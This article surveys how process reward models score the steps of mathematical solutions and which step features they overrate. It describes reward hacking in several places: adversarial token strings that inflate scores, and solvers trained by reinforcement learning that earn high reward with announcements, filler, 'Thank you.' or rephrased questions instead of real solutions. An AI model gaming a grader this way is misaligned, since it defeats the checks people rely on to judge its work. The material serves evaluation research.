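# Which features of reasoning steps process reward models overrate, and why

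## What does a process reward model score, and when is a step overrated?

A process reward model (PRM) is a language model retrained to grade reasoning. Given a problem and another model's step-by-step solution, it scores each step based on the problem and the steps up to that point. An outcome reward model, the older design, gives one score to the whole solution, usually for whether the final answer looks right. Step scores can show where a solution goes wrong. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) described the best-known early PRM, from OpenAI. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, this PRM picked one with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems on a 500-problem mathematics test. An outcome reward model and a majority vote over the final answers both did worse.

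A process reward model overrates a step when it gives the step a higher score than its correctness, or its contribution to the solution, warrants. Researchers disagree about which of these a step score should measure, and a step can be excellent by one measure and worthless by the other.

### Steps and scores

Layout largely determines what counts as a step. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that wrote their solutions to put each step on a new line. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, split solutions at blank lines. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) warn in their survey, *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, that such rules produce steps of uneven size because models format their solutions differently. One step may contain several lines of algebra and the next only the remark "now we simplify", and the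 PRM has to score both.

To score a step, the PRM predicts one more token at the step's end. Only two candidates matter, one standing for "correct" and the other for "incorrect", often a plus and a minus sign. The network assigns each of them a raw number, its logit. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CoLD*, write the score as

score = exp(l₊) / (exp(l₊) + exp(l₋))

where l₊ is the logit of the "correct" token and l₋ that of the "incorrect" token. The result always lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the gap between the two logits. Equal logits give 0.5, a lead of 2 for "correct" gives 0.88, and a lead of 4 gives 0.98. The formula has no separate term for how much a step matters. A trivial remark and the decisive equation of a proof can both score 0.98, provided the network is equally sure of each.

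Some PRMs compute the score differently. One published PRM from Qwen, Alibaba's language-model team, subtracts the "incorrect" probability from the "correct" one, which gives a score between −1 and 1 that carries the same information on a different scale. Some PRMs replace the token prediction with a small output layer that produces a number directly. Generative verifiers write out a check of the step before judging it.

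### What the scores are for

The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N, where a model writes N solutions to one problem and the user keeps the one the PRM scores highest. To get one number per solution, researchers take the minimum of the step scores, their product, or the last step's score.

In guided search, the scores matter earlier, while the solution is still being written. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) describes a common form, beam search. The program holds a fixed number of unfinished solutions, samples several possible next steps for each, scores them all, and continues with only the highest-scoring few. An overrated step can therefore displace another unfinished solution, which the search then never completes.

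Scores can also be used to choose where to start repairing a solution. In *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, a 2026 paper, the solving model goes back to its lowest-scoring step and rewrites everything from there. If the faulty step scores well, the rewrite starts at the wrong step.

The remaining uses are in training. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes how developers use the scores to filter model-written solutions before training on them, and as rewards in reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises on problems and shifts towards whatever earned a high reward, so it learns to write filler if filler scores well.

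### Validity, value and progress

Validity is the most familiar thing to measure. A step is valid if it is true and follows from the problem and the earlier steps, and *VersaPRM* (2025) defines its scores in roughly these words. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) pointed out that the literature had no formal definition of a correct step. It proposed axioms for one, including that a solution made up entirely of correct steps must reach the right answer.

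Steps that follow a mistake are harder to judge. If a solution gets the price of a shirt wrong and then correctly doubles that price for two shirts, the doubling could be labelled correct or incorrect. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) treats such steps as ambiguous and records only the position of the first error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labelling at the first mistake, but under the 2024 axioms every step after an error is incorrect.

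A step's value is the probability that a given model, continuing from that step, reaches the correct final answer. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines step quality as this probability. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) does the same but uses the reinforcement learning term, Q-value. The value depends on the model, since a strong model may recover from reasoning that leads a weak one to a wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues would reserve the name "process reward model" for models that judge validity and call those that estimate value "value models", but most of the literature uses one name for both.

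A step's validity and value often differ in real solutions. Lee and Hockenmaier cite ProcessBench, a collection of model-written solutions in which people have marked the first error. In its hardest set, which has olympiad-level problems, 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right answer contained an invalid step.

Progress is the change in value that a step brings about:

progress = value after the step − value before it

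Setlur and colleagues, who argue for this measure, give an example from beam search. One step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 but starts from a promising position, while another raises it by 0.20 from a poorer position. A search that ranks by value alone keeps the harmful step because its solution still has the higher value. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) similarly evaluates a step by subtracting the reward model's score at the end of the previous step from its score at the end of the current one.

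### One problem, five steps

Suppose a problem says that a shirt costs $40 after a 20% discount and asks for the original price. The answer is $50, because 80% of 50 is 40. A model starts its solution with "Let p be the original price". From there it reaches 50 in 70 of 100 attempts, so the value so far is 0.70. The table lists five possible next steps and the ideal score for each under the three meanings. The validity scores follow from the arithmetic. The value figures are invented, but plausible for a small model.

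| Next step | Validity | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restatement: "The shirt costs 40 after a 20% discount, and we want p." | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Empty check: "Let me check, this is consistent." | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| False reversal: "Undo a 20% cut with a 20% rise, so p = 48." | 0 | 0.10 | −0.60 |
| Lucky 50: "20% of 40 is 10, so p = 40 + 10 = 50." | 0 | 0.95 | +0.25 |
| Equation: "The sale price is 80% of p, so 0.8p = 40." | 1 | 0.95 | +0.25 |

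The restatement scores as well as the equation on validity, since neither contains an error, but it scores nothing on progress. The empty check doesn't check anything, yet it scores just as well on validity, only because the opening line it follows is consistent with the problem. The same words would be false if they came after the false reversal.

The false reversal sounds reasonable but is wrong, because 20% off 48 leaves 38.40. Its value is above zero only because the model sometimes corrects the error by starting again. The lucky 50 relies on a false reason (20% of 40 is 8), but a model that continues from it will usually just repeat the 50 as its answer. The step therefore gets the lowest possible validity score but the same value and progress scores as the equation.

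The last two columns would change with a stronger solver. A model that solves this problem 99 times in 100 from the opening line will do about as well after the restatement or the equation, so both steps show almost no measured progress. Setlur and colleagues analyze this effect for a solver that makes K attempts and keeps a correct one if there is one. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, the K attempts succeed with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. With K = 4, the values 0.70 and 0.95 from the table become 0.992 and 0.99999, and the equation's lead over the restatement shrinks from 0.25 to about 0.008. On a hard problem, four attempts widen the gap instead, raising 0.10 and 0.20 to 0.34 and 0.59.

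They conclude that the continuing model should be neither too weak nor too strong. When they searched with Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, four attempts worked better than two or thirty-two. When they used a strong solver's values as the reward in reinforcement learning, the trained model ended up only rephrasing the question instead of solving it. A strong solver succeeds as easily from a rephrased question as from a real start on the problem, so rephrasing earned full reward.

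### Overrated by which measure?

If steps are judged by validity, an overrated step is a wrong step with a high score, that is, a false positive. The false reversal and the lucky 50 can be overrated in this sense, but the restatement cannot, because it is valid.

If the score is meant to measure value, a step is overrated when its score exceeds the actual success rate from that point. A score of 0.95 would be 0.25 too high for the restatement and exactly right for the lucky 50. If the score is meant to measure progress, a step is overrated when it is scored as if it had moved the solution forward, though it left the value unchanged or lowered it. The restatement and the empty check are typical cases. Both are also no-progress steps, which contain nothing false and leave the value unchanged.

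A PRM that gives the restatement 0.98 may therefore be doing what its makers intended. The score becomes misleading when it is read as a measure of contribution, for instance in a search that can keep only the restatement or the equation. A single number cannot measure both correctness and contribution, so some designs produce two. *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (2024) computes one score for validity and another for redundancy, where a redundant step is valid but does not help solve the problem. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) gives its model one output for correctness so far and another for the probability of later success.

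Which measure matters depends on the task. Best-of-N on a mathematics test counts only final answers, so the solution that reached 50 by luck does no harm there. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) names settings, such as education and software agents that use tools, where a single wrong step can cause trouble even if the final answer is right. For example, a student who copies that solution learns that 20% of 40 is 10.

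Progress also needs care as a standard, because a step that makes none may still be useful. Setlur and colleagues suggest that a model may have to write trivial or repetitive steps on its way to an answer. *Valid ≠ Necessary* (Lee and Yu, 2026) offers some evidence for this, using a rougher measure of progress: how far a step shifts a numerical summary of the text so far. Deleting the steps that scored low cut accuracy on school-level word problems by 5.38%, and merging such steps into their neighbours instead recovered much of the loss. People also disagree about which steps are dispensable. Lee and Hockenmaier mention the line "A part of something is present in that something", which is labelled necessary in one dataset and unnecessary in another.

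*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) finds that when existing PRMs judge validity, they consistently label too many steps correct. Lightman and colleagues had already noticed a slight bias of this kind in their largest PRM, so when they used it to label data for smaller models, they counted a step as wrong if the PRM put the chance of an error above 20%.

What a PRM's score means depends on its training labels. Lightman and colleagues hired people to mark about 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) used rollouts instead of human labels. Rollouts are sampled continuations of a partial solution, and they show how often it leads to the right answer. Zhang and colleagues also tried a judging model, a general-purpose language model with 72 billion parameters prompted to verify each step. People and judging models are asked mainly about validity, whereas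 rollouts measure value. Lee and Hockenmaier observe that recent work seldom distinguishes the two, and that researchers commonly train a PRM on one and test it on the other.

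## How can a high score be traced to a surface feature?

A correlation between a word and high scores doesn't show that the PRM rewards the word. Suppose that, across thousands of scored steps, those containing "therefore" average 0.90 and all others average 0.70. The PRM may be rewarding the word, but a PRM that gave 1 to every correct step and 0 to every wrong one would produce the same averages if 90% of the "therefore" steps and 70% of the others were correct. Models may write "therefore" mostly when a result really does follow. A missing correlation doesn't show that a phrase has no effect on the score, either. If models write "let me check" mostly on hard problems, where they make more mistakes, a PRM could reward the phrase and still give those steps lower scores on average.

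To show that a feature raises the score, a researcher must separate it from correctness. One way is a perturbation test, which changes the feature in an existing solution and compares the scores before and after. Another is to plant errors of a known kind in correct solutions and count how many the PRM accepts. Researchers can also optimize against the PRM by using a program to search for the highest-scoring text, then inspecting the results.

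### Editing a solution and comparing the scores

Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Under Attack*, built a set of perturbation tests called PRM-BiasBench. It contains thousands of pairs, each made up of a solution from ProcessBench and an edited copy. For each pair they measured

ΔR = R(edited) − R(original)

where R is the score of the whole solution. They tested two PRMs with 7 billion parameters, one from the developer Skywork and one from Qwen (Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, or Qwen-PRM-7B for short). For Skywork's PRM, which estimates the chance of success, R is the last step's score. For Qwen's, which looks for the first error, R is the lowest step score. There are eight types of edit.

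| Edit | What changes | What the score should do |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Word choice and sentence structure | Stay the same |
| More words | The same step at greater length | Stay the same |
| Fewer words | The same step, shortened | Stay the same |
| Reordering | The order of statements within a step | Stay the same |
| Swapped question | The solution now follows an unrelated problem | Fall |
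| Changed numbers | The problem has new numbers, the solution the old ones | Fall |
| Invented assumption | A step gains an assumption that nothing supports | Fall |
| Missing question | The PRM sees only the solution | Fall |

The harmless edits changed the average score by at most 0.04, while the damaging ones lowered it by amounts that varied widely between edits and between the two PRMs.

The pairs are less reliable than this design suggests. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, both wrote and checked the edits, and people reviewed only the pairs whose score had moved by more than 0.5. In one published example of the "more words" edit, the original step and the longer version both divide 8x = 12 by 4 and conclude that x = 3. Both are wrong, because dividing by 4 gives 2x = 3, so x is 1.5. The edit preserved the meaning, but a good PRM would score both versions near 0, and the unchanged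 score would be mistaken for evidence that the PRM ignores wordiness.

The review rule also meant that if an edit intended to do damage failed to lower the score, nobody checked whether it had done any. The published example of an invented assumption adds a remark that a and b are both greater than 20 to a remainder calculation. If no later step uses the remark, the rest of the solution may still be sound, and a PRM that barely changes its score has not made much of a mistake. The published results are also inconsistent. According to the text, Skywork's PRM lowers its score more than Qwen's does when the question is swapped, but the table of averages shows the opposite.

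The choice of R matters as well. If R is the lowest step score, an edit can flatter any other step without changing R at all, so the test will miss it. Averaging the step scores has the opposite drawback, which Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, work out exactly. If a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone inserts m steps with an average of s, the solution's average changes by

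m / (k + m) × (s − r)

Adding two restatements that score 0.90 each to ten steps that average 0.70 raises the average by about 0.03. This would happen even if the process reward model gave every true statement 0.90, whether or not it was a restatement.

*EST-PRM* is a newer set of perturbation tests. Shihab and colleagues had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model solve 1,000 math problems several times each, and planted an error in half of the solutions. They then inserted restatements and empty checks, reordered steps that did not depend on each other, or added words like "clearly". After filtering, 4,687 solutions remained.

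Human checking was more thorough than for PRM-BiasBench. Three annotators, who knew neither the type of edit nor the scores, judged a sample of 500 edited solutions. They found the reasoning intact in 98.9% of the cases with added confidence words, 96.4% of those with inserted steps and 88.7% of those with reordered steps. A control edit inserted neutral filler. With Math-Shepherd-7B, a PRM trained on rollouts, inserted restatements lowered the correlation between score and correctness by 0.128 and neutral filler lowered it by only 0.012, so extra text alone does not explain the effect.

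Shihab and colleagues measure rising scores and lost correlation separately, because either can occur without the other. An edit that adds 0.1 to every solution's score raises the average but keeps the order the same. If it adds 0.1 to some scores and subtracts 0.1 from others at random, the average stays the same but the ranking gets worse. A uniform bonus for a feature is harmless only when every solution has that feature. In a real best-of-N pool, some solutions contain restatements and others don't, so those that do can rank above better ones.

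*EST-PRM* also has weaknesses. It counts a solution as correct if the final answer is right, regardless of the steps, and it averages step scores even for PRMs designed to combine them differently. Its Skywork results call for caution because it names an 8-billion-parameter Skywork PRM, while the other papers list versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters.

### Benchmarks with marked or planted errors

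ProcessBench, which supplied the solutions for PRM-BiasBench, contains errors that models made on their own. *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives ProcessBench's size as 3,400 solutions, averaging 7.1 steps each. The problems come from four collections of increasing difficulty, which *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* lists as GSM8K (school-level word problems), MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The PRM must identify the step that people marked as the first error, or judge the solution error-free.

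This produces two accuracies, one for solutions that contain an error (a) and one for solutions that don't (b). The benchmark's main score, F1, is their harmonic mean, 2ab / (a + b), which is closer to the lower of the two. A PRM that accepted every step would have accuracies of 0% and 100% and an F1 of 0. On GSM8K, Math-Shepherd-7B found the first error in 32.4% of the faulty solutions and accepted 91.7% of the correct ones, for an F1 of 47.9.

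A PRM can have low accuracy on faulty solutions even when it doesn't miss the error, because it may flag a step too early. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examined first-error judgments made without access to later steps. The PRM flagged the right step in 49.2% of cases, flagged a wrong one in 37.6%, and missed the error altogether in only 13.2%. Natural errors also make it hard to trace a high score to a particular feature, because the steps the PRM misses differ in many ways at once from those it catches.

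PRMBench offers more control. Song and colleagues took fully correct solutions from PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues' collection of human-labelled steps, and asked GPT-4o to introduce errors. The benchmark has 6,216 problems and 83,456 step labels. Solutions average 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 are wrong.

Song and colleagues divide the benchmark into nine categories, usually called error types. Two concern simplicity: redundant steps and circular reasoning. Four concern soundness: false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, and false claims made with great confidence. Two more test sensitivity to detail, using missing conditions and statements altered so slightly that they still look right. The ninth tests whether the PRM accepts different correct solutions to the same problem, so it contains no errors.

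The overall result, the PRMScore, combines two F1 values, and the published figures match a simple average of them. The ordinary F1 measures how well the PRM identifies correct steps. It is the harmonic mean of the share of accepted steps that are correct and the share of correct steps that the PRM accepts. The negative F1 does the same for rejected and wrong steps. Qwen-PRM-7B has an F1 of 91.5 and a negative F1 of 39.4, which gives a PRMScore of 65.5. Correct steps are so common in PRMBench that a PRM accepting every step would also have an F1 of about 91.5, which means only the negative F1 shows that Qwen-PRM-7B can tell wrong steps from correct ones.

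PRMBench has weak points too, including its labels. Five volunteers checked a tenth of the problems and found the changes correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them, so as many as one problem in thirteen may have a doubtful label. Some labels also depend on what a score should mean. In the redundancy category, a true but unnecessary step counts as an error, such as one that repeats a correct division "to confirm" it, but a PRM that scores validity ought to accept that step.

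The same problem appears outside the redundancy category. In a published trigonometry example, GPT-4o made the solution use the formula for a sum of sines where the problem called for a product. The benchmark marks the line containing the formula as an error, although the formula is a true identity that is merely useless here. *AgentProcessBench* (2026), which has human labels for the steps of tool-using AI agents, handles such cases with a neutral label for exploratory actions that contribute nothing. The models it tested as judges had trouble telling neutral steps from errors.

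Scores on both benchmarks have risen. In 2025, the best model that Song and colleagues tested reached a PRMScore of 68.8, while human volunteers scored 83.8 on a sample. In November 2026, the 14-billion-parameter model from Zhang, Jiao and colleagues reached 74.6, along with an average F1 of 75.8 on ProcessBench. This model has the advantage of reading the rest of the solution before judging a step. A PRM guiding a search can't do that unless the program first completes each unfinished solution. The model's training data also came partly from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excluded all models trained on PRM800K from its PRMBench comparison because of this overlap.

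### Optimizing against the PRM

Edits and planted errors can only test features that somebody has thought of, but optimization does not require choosing a feature in advance. Tiwari and colleagues tried optimization in two ways, both on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong secondary-school students.

Tiwari and colleagues used the PRM's gradients, which show how small changes in the input affect the score, to find a string of 100 tokens that made flawed solutions score well. Appending the string to eight such solutions raised their average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter PRM from 0.237 to 0.954. On eight solutions to other problems, it raised the average from 0.305 to 0.924. The strings found with this method consisted mostly of formatting and mathematical connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus". The attack had little effect on Skywork's 7-billion-parameter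 PRM, whose average on the new problems rose from 0.320 to 0.377, and it failed against Qwen-PRM-7B. Tiwari and colleagues suggest that Qwen's PRM is protected by taking the minimum of the step scores, because raising one step's score tends to lower another's.

The other experiment used reinforcement learning to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, with the PRM's score as the only reward. With Skywork's smaller PRM, the reward climbed above 0.8 while accuracy never rose beyond 3 to 4%. To find out what was earning the reward, Tiwari and colleagues rephrased the trained model's solutions without changing the mathematics. On new problems, the average score had risen from 0.246 before training to 0.641 after it, and rephrasing lowered it to 0.472. By this measure, wording accounts for 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%.

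The 43% figure depends on the assumption that rephrasing does not itself lower scores. The PRM-BiasBench results give this some support, since rephrasing ordinary solutions lowered the scores from Skywork's larger PRM by only 0.02 on average, but the 43% comes from the smaller PRM. The other 57% may not reflect better mathematics, because so few answers were right.

Optimization finds whichever weakness is easiest to reach. A string of 100 connectives almost never appears in a normal solution, so the first experiment proves that one PRM can badly overrate flawed reasoning but gives little evidence of how often it does. The training run is closer to real use because the model produced ordinary text.

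### General leniency or a taste for one feature?

A PRM may accept a wrong step because some feature of the step looks good, or because the PRM accepts nearly every step. The table shows how several models did on PRMBench. The figures for Qwen-PRM-7B and ThinkPRM-7B, a generative verifier, come from *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, and the rest come from Song and colleagues.

| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected |
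|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 95.0% | 13.0% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-PRM-72B | 93.8% | 38.7% |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 82.9% | 58.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 51.5% | 61.1% |
| Skywork-7B | 30.1% | 79.7% |

Approval from a lenient PRM carries little information about whether a step is correct. An average PRMBench solution has 13.4 steps, of which 2.1 (about 16%) are wrong. Qwen-PRM-7B accepts 95.4% of the correct steps and 69.3% of the wrong ones, or about 10.8 correct steps and 1.5 wrong ones per solution. About 12% of the steps it accepts are therefore wrong, compared with 16% of all steps. Its rejections are more informative, since about 55% of the steps it rejects are wrong.

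The redundant steps that PRMBench counts as errors explain only a little of this. They make up roughly 12% of the wrong steps, and leaving them out would raise Qwen-PRM-7B's rejection rate from 30.7% to about 34%.

Not every PRM is lenient. Math-Shepherd-7B rejects almost half of the correct steps. Skywork-7B looks harsher still, but Song and colleagues publish two conflicting sets of figures for it. Their table comparing accuracy on correct and wrong steps gives 30.1% and 79.7%, with a PRMScore of 36.2. Their detailed results give 88.5% and 42.7%, with a PRMScore of 65.1, which would make the model lenient. Published figures also differ for GenPRM-7B, a generative verifier. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* reports that it accepts only 52.3% of correct steps, with a PRMScore of 50.5, while Zhang, Jiao and colleagues report a PRMScore of 67.4 for a model of the same name.

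Leniency also depends on the cut-off between "correct" and "wrong". If a PRM gives correct steps 0.8 and wrong ones 0.6, it accepts everything at a cut-off of 0.5 and makes no mistakes at 0.7. On a benchmark of reasoning about images, *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* follows the standard procedure of choosing the cut-off that gives each model its highest F1. This makes the comparison fairer but can hide how lenient a model would be at 0.5. Best-of-N and beam search use only the order of the scores, not a cut-off, so a lenient PRM can still be useful there if it ranks steps well.

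A PRM's preference for a particular feature can be detected only by scoring the same step with and without it, using both correct and wrong steps. Suppose a correct step scores 0.90 and a wrong one scores 0.70. If adding "clearly" changes neither score, the 0.70 reflects leniency rather than a preference for the word. If both scores rise by 0.05, the PRM rewards the word whether or not the step is correct. If only the wrong step's score rises, say to 0.85, the word is masking the error, which is the worst outcome for anyone who relies on the scores to find mistakes.

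### What false positives cost in best-of-N

Leniency limits what best-of-N can achieve, and *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* derives that limit for a simplified PRM. Suppose the PRM only accepts or rejects whole solutions, and the user picks at random among the accepted ones. Let p be the share of sampled solutions that are correct, and let a be the false-positive rate, meaning the share of wrong solutions that the PRM accepts. Assume for now that it accepts every correct solution.

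A sampled solution is then correct and accepted with probability p, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)a. Among the accepted solutions, the share that is correct is

p / (p + (1 − p)a)

Sampling more solutions makes it more likely that at least one gets a yes but doesn't change this share. Best-of-N accuracy therefore approaches this share and never exceeds it.

If 30% of the solutions are correct and the PRM accepts all of them along with half of the wrong ones, the ceiling on accuracy is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.35) = 0.46. If it accepts only a tenth of the wrong ones, the ceiling rises to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.07) = 0.81. The more lenient PRM accepts at least one of eight samples more than 99.9% of the time, so sampling a hundred would gain almost nothing.

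Wrongly rejecting correct solutions does less harm, provided the PRM never accepts a wrong one. If it rejects half of the correct solutions, each sample has a 15% chance of being correct and accepted. Eight samples then contain an accepted solution 73% of the time, and 32 samples 99% of the time. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* concludes that false negatives only slow best-of-N down. This no longer holds once the PRM makes both kinds of mistake. If it rejects a share b of the correct solutions, the ceiling becomes

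p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

With p = 0.3 and both a and b at 0.5, the result is 0.30, no better than picking a solution at random.

The a in these formulas is a rate for whole solutions, so it can't be set to 69.3%, the share of wrong steps that Qwen-PRM-7B accepts. A solution might pass only if the PRM accepts every step. Under that rule, if the PRM's mistakes on different steps were independent, a 13-step solution with two wrong steps would pass about 29% of the time, and one with no wrong steps only about 54% of the time. With p = 0.3, the ceiling would then be about 0.45. The mistakes are unlikely to be independent, though, because a PRM that accepts a false claim will probably also accept the steps that build on it.

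The yes-or-no assumption matters more. Real PRMs give graded scores, and best-of-N selects the solution with the highest score. If correct solutions usually outscore the wrong ones that the PRM would also accept, accuracy can exceed the ceiling. If the highest scores go to wrong solutions with a feature the PRM overrates, accuracy falls below the ceiling, and sampling more solutions lowers it further because more of them will have that feature.

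Best-of-N results do not closely follow the PRMBench ranking. Song and colleagues had several PRMs choose among eight solutions per problem from QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Averaged over MATH and OlympiadBench, Math-Shepherd-7B picked a right answer for 74.3% of problems and Qwen-PRM-7B for 73.4%, although their PRMScores are 47.0 and 65.5. The rank correlation between PRMScore and best-of-N accuracy was −0.05 across seven PRMs on these two collections, and 0.28 across thirteen PRMs on four collections. In the smaller comparison, the PRMs' best-of-N results were within about two and a half percentage points of each other, so their order means little.

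## Do steps that restate, repeat or announce score well?

Open PRMs accept most steps that add nothing to a solution, about as readily as they accept useful steps. Three kinds are common. A restatement gives the problem's information again. A repetition goes over earlier work, sometimes after a detour. An announcement states a plan, such as "now we find the original price", without carrying it out. All three are no-progress steps because they leave the value of the solution unchanged.

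### Redundant and circular steps

PRMBench, the benchmark of planted errors, has separate categories for redundancy and circular reasoning. Song and colleagues define a redundant step as one whose removal leaves the solution correct. If a correct solution goes from A to B, the redundant version goes from A to C to B, and the circular version goes from A to C, back to A, and then to B. GPT-4o added such steps to correct solutions to produce 758 examples for each category.

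In 2025, 14 open PRMs averaged a PRMScore of 50.5 on redundancy and 52.9 on circular reasoning. Humans scored 80.2 and 81.7, but each figure comes from only one volunteer judging 50 solutions. ReasonEval-7B, which scores redundancy separately, had the highest redundancy result of the open PRMs, at 61.0. The circular reasoning average is less certain because the benchmark's detailed results list lower scores for the two Skywork models, which would reduce the average to 49.9.

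A PRM that accepted every step would get a PRMScore of 46.5 in the redundancy category, where about 13% of steps are redundant, so a score near 50 does not mean that a model is right half the time. The open PRMs' average in this category is only four points higher. For circular reasoning, where about 27% of steps count as errors, a PRM that accepted everything would get 42.

The rejection rates are easier to interpret, because a PRM that can detect redundancy should reject redundant steps much more often than the other steps in the same solutions. The table shows both rates for several models that Song and colleagues tested, and the same comparison for circular reasoning.

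| Model | Redundant steps rejected | Other steps rejected | Circular steps rejected | Other steps rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 1.2% | 3.9% | 9.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 3.5% | 2.0% | 16.3% | 3.9% |
| Qwen-PRM-72B | 5.4% | 2.6% | 22.8% | 5.7% |
| ReasonEval-7B | 25.1% | 6.0% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 43.7% | 44.4% | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, prompted to judge | 47.1% | 9.1% | 44.0% | 17.2% |
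| GPT-4o, prompted to judge | 70.4% | 33.5% | 66.2% | 34.6% |

Qwen-PRM-7B accepts more than 96% of the redundant steps. The larger Qwen model accepts almost as many, so size alone does not solve the problem. Math-Shepherd-7B rejects many redundant steps, but it rejects useful ones just as often. RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B rejects redundant steps less often than other steps, which is the only sign in the table of a preference for them. Even that may be because a step that repeats a correct line is easier to get right than a new calculation.

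On average, the 14 open PRMs reject 17.9% of redundant steps and 14.5% of other steps. Most of these models reject both kinds at nearly the same rate.

Both Qwen models reject circular steps about four times as often as other redundant steps. Some circular steps may be easier to catch because they use a conclusion to support itself, which is a logical error as well as redundant. Even so, Qwen-PRM-7B accepts five out of six circular steps.

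Process reward models can also miss redundancy outside mathematics. Song and colleagues planted errors in solutions to biology, chemistry and physics problems, where Qwen-PRM-72B scored between 42 and 45 on redundancy and ReasonEval-7B between 69 and 75. All these results are from 2025, and overall PRMScores have risen since then, so newer models may also be better at spotting redundancy.

### Announcements

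In the clearest example, a model earned a high reward by writing only an announcement. Tiwari and colleagues ran their reinforcement learning experiment on AIME problems with Qwen-PRM-7B as well as with Skywork's PRM. With Qwen-PRM-7B, the reward rose to 1.0 and accuracy fell to 0% within the first 100 training steps. The model had learned to write "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step" and then stop.

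In this experiment, a solution's reward was its lowest step score. A one-step solution's reward was therefore the score of its only step, so the PRM must have scored the announcement close to the maximum. That does not prove that the PRM scores announcements higher than correct algebra, since ten correct steps that each scored 0.99 would also have received a reward of 0.99. But a small model seldom writes ten correct steps on an AIME problem, and a single bad step sets the reward for the whole attempt, while the announcement contains nothing that could be wrong.

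Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, found that announcements became more common instead. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2 model with a reward equal to the sum of the PRM's scores for all the steps, plus a bonus for a correct final answer. The PRM was the same size and was trained on rollout labels, which count a step as good if the solver can still succeed from it.

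One of the problems asked for the tenth term of a number sequence. The trained model began with these steps, none of which contains a calculation:

| Step | PRM score |
|---|---|
| "Understand pattern." | 0.98 |
| "Find known numbers." | 0.97 |
| "Establish formula." | 0.96 |
| "Plug numbers into formula." | 0.94 |
| "Solve." | 0.93 |

Later steps shrank to single words and emoji, and their scores fell. "Ready" got 0.12 and "nothing" got 0.13. The PRM apparently scored solution headings higher than nonsense, although the low scores may also reflect the long run of empty steps before them.

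Even low-scoring steps increased the model's reward, because the step scores were added together. A right answer was worth 5 points, so 39 steps scoring 0.13 each would add slightly more than solving the problem. The total reward for this solution was 146.42, which would take more than 140 steps even if each one scored the full point. After one pass through the training problems, the model solved 11.2% of the MATH test problems, down from 24.9% before training. Rewarding only the right answer raised accuracy to 30.6%.

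Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, found the same tendency in a 7-billion-parameter PRM trained on PRM800K, the human-labelled collection behind PRMBench. When they trained a solver on the sum of the PRM's step scores, the solver learned to plan without solving. Asked to compute 1/cos²10° + 1/sin²20° + 1/sin²40°, it wrote seven steps about which trigonometric identities to use. The seventh described adding the results, but the solver had not calculated any.

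Cheng and colleagues call these "thinking" steps and attribute the failure to the high scores the steps receive. One of their published examples, a nine-step solution to a problem about rotating a complex number, suggests a more complicated explanation. The three thinking steps scored 0.97, 0.75 and 0.99. The six solving steps scored 0.90, −0.53, 0.70, −0.70, −0.22 and −0.32, where negative means wrong.

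Thinking steps averaged 0.90 and solving steps averaged −0.03, but most of that gap comes from mistakes in the solution. The four negative scores went to steps that were wrong, and the two correct solving steps averaged 0.80. If half of this solver's calculations were right, and right and wrong steps scored as they did here, solving would average about 0.18 per step. The solver would then score higher by continuing to plan, even if the PRM scored plans no higher than correct algebra.

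Song and colleagues report that the same PRM rejects 5.2% of redundant steps and 4.8% of other steps on PRMBench. It too seems to treat redundant steps much like other steps, rather than favouring them.

Cheng and colleagues then replaced the sum with a reward based on the lowest step score. Solvers stopped producing endless plans, and training stayed stable for much longer. After about 270 training steps, however, a solver trained only on the PRM's scores began answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all, and still earned high rewards. The researchers point out that the PRM scores each step using only the text up to that step. "Thank you" contains no mathematical error, and the PRM cannot detect that no solution will follow.

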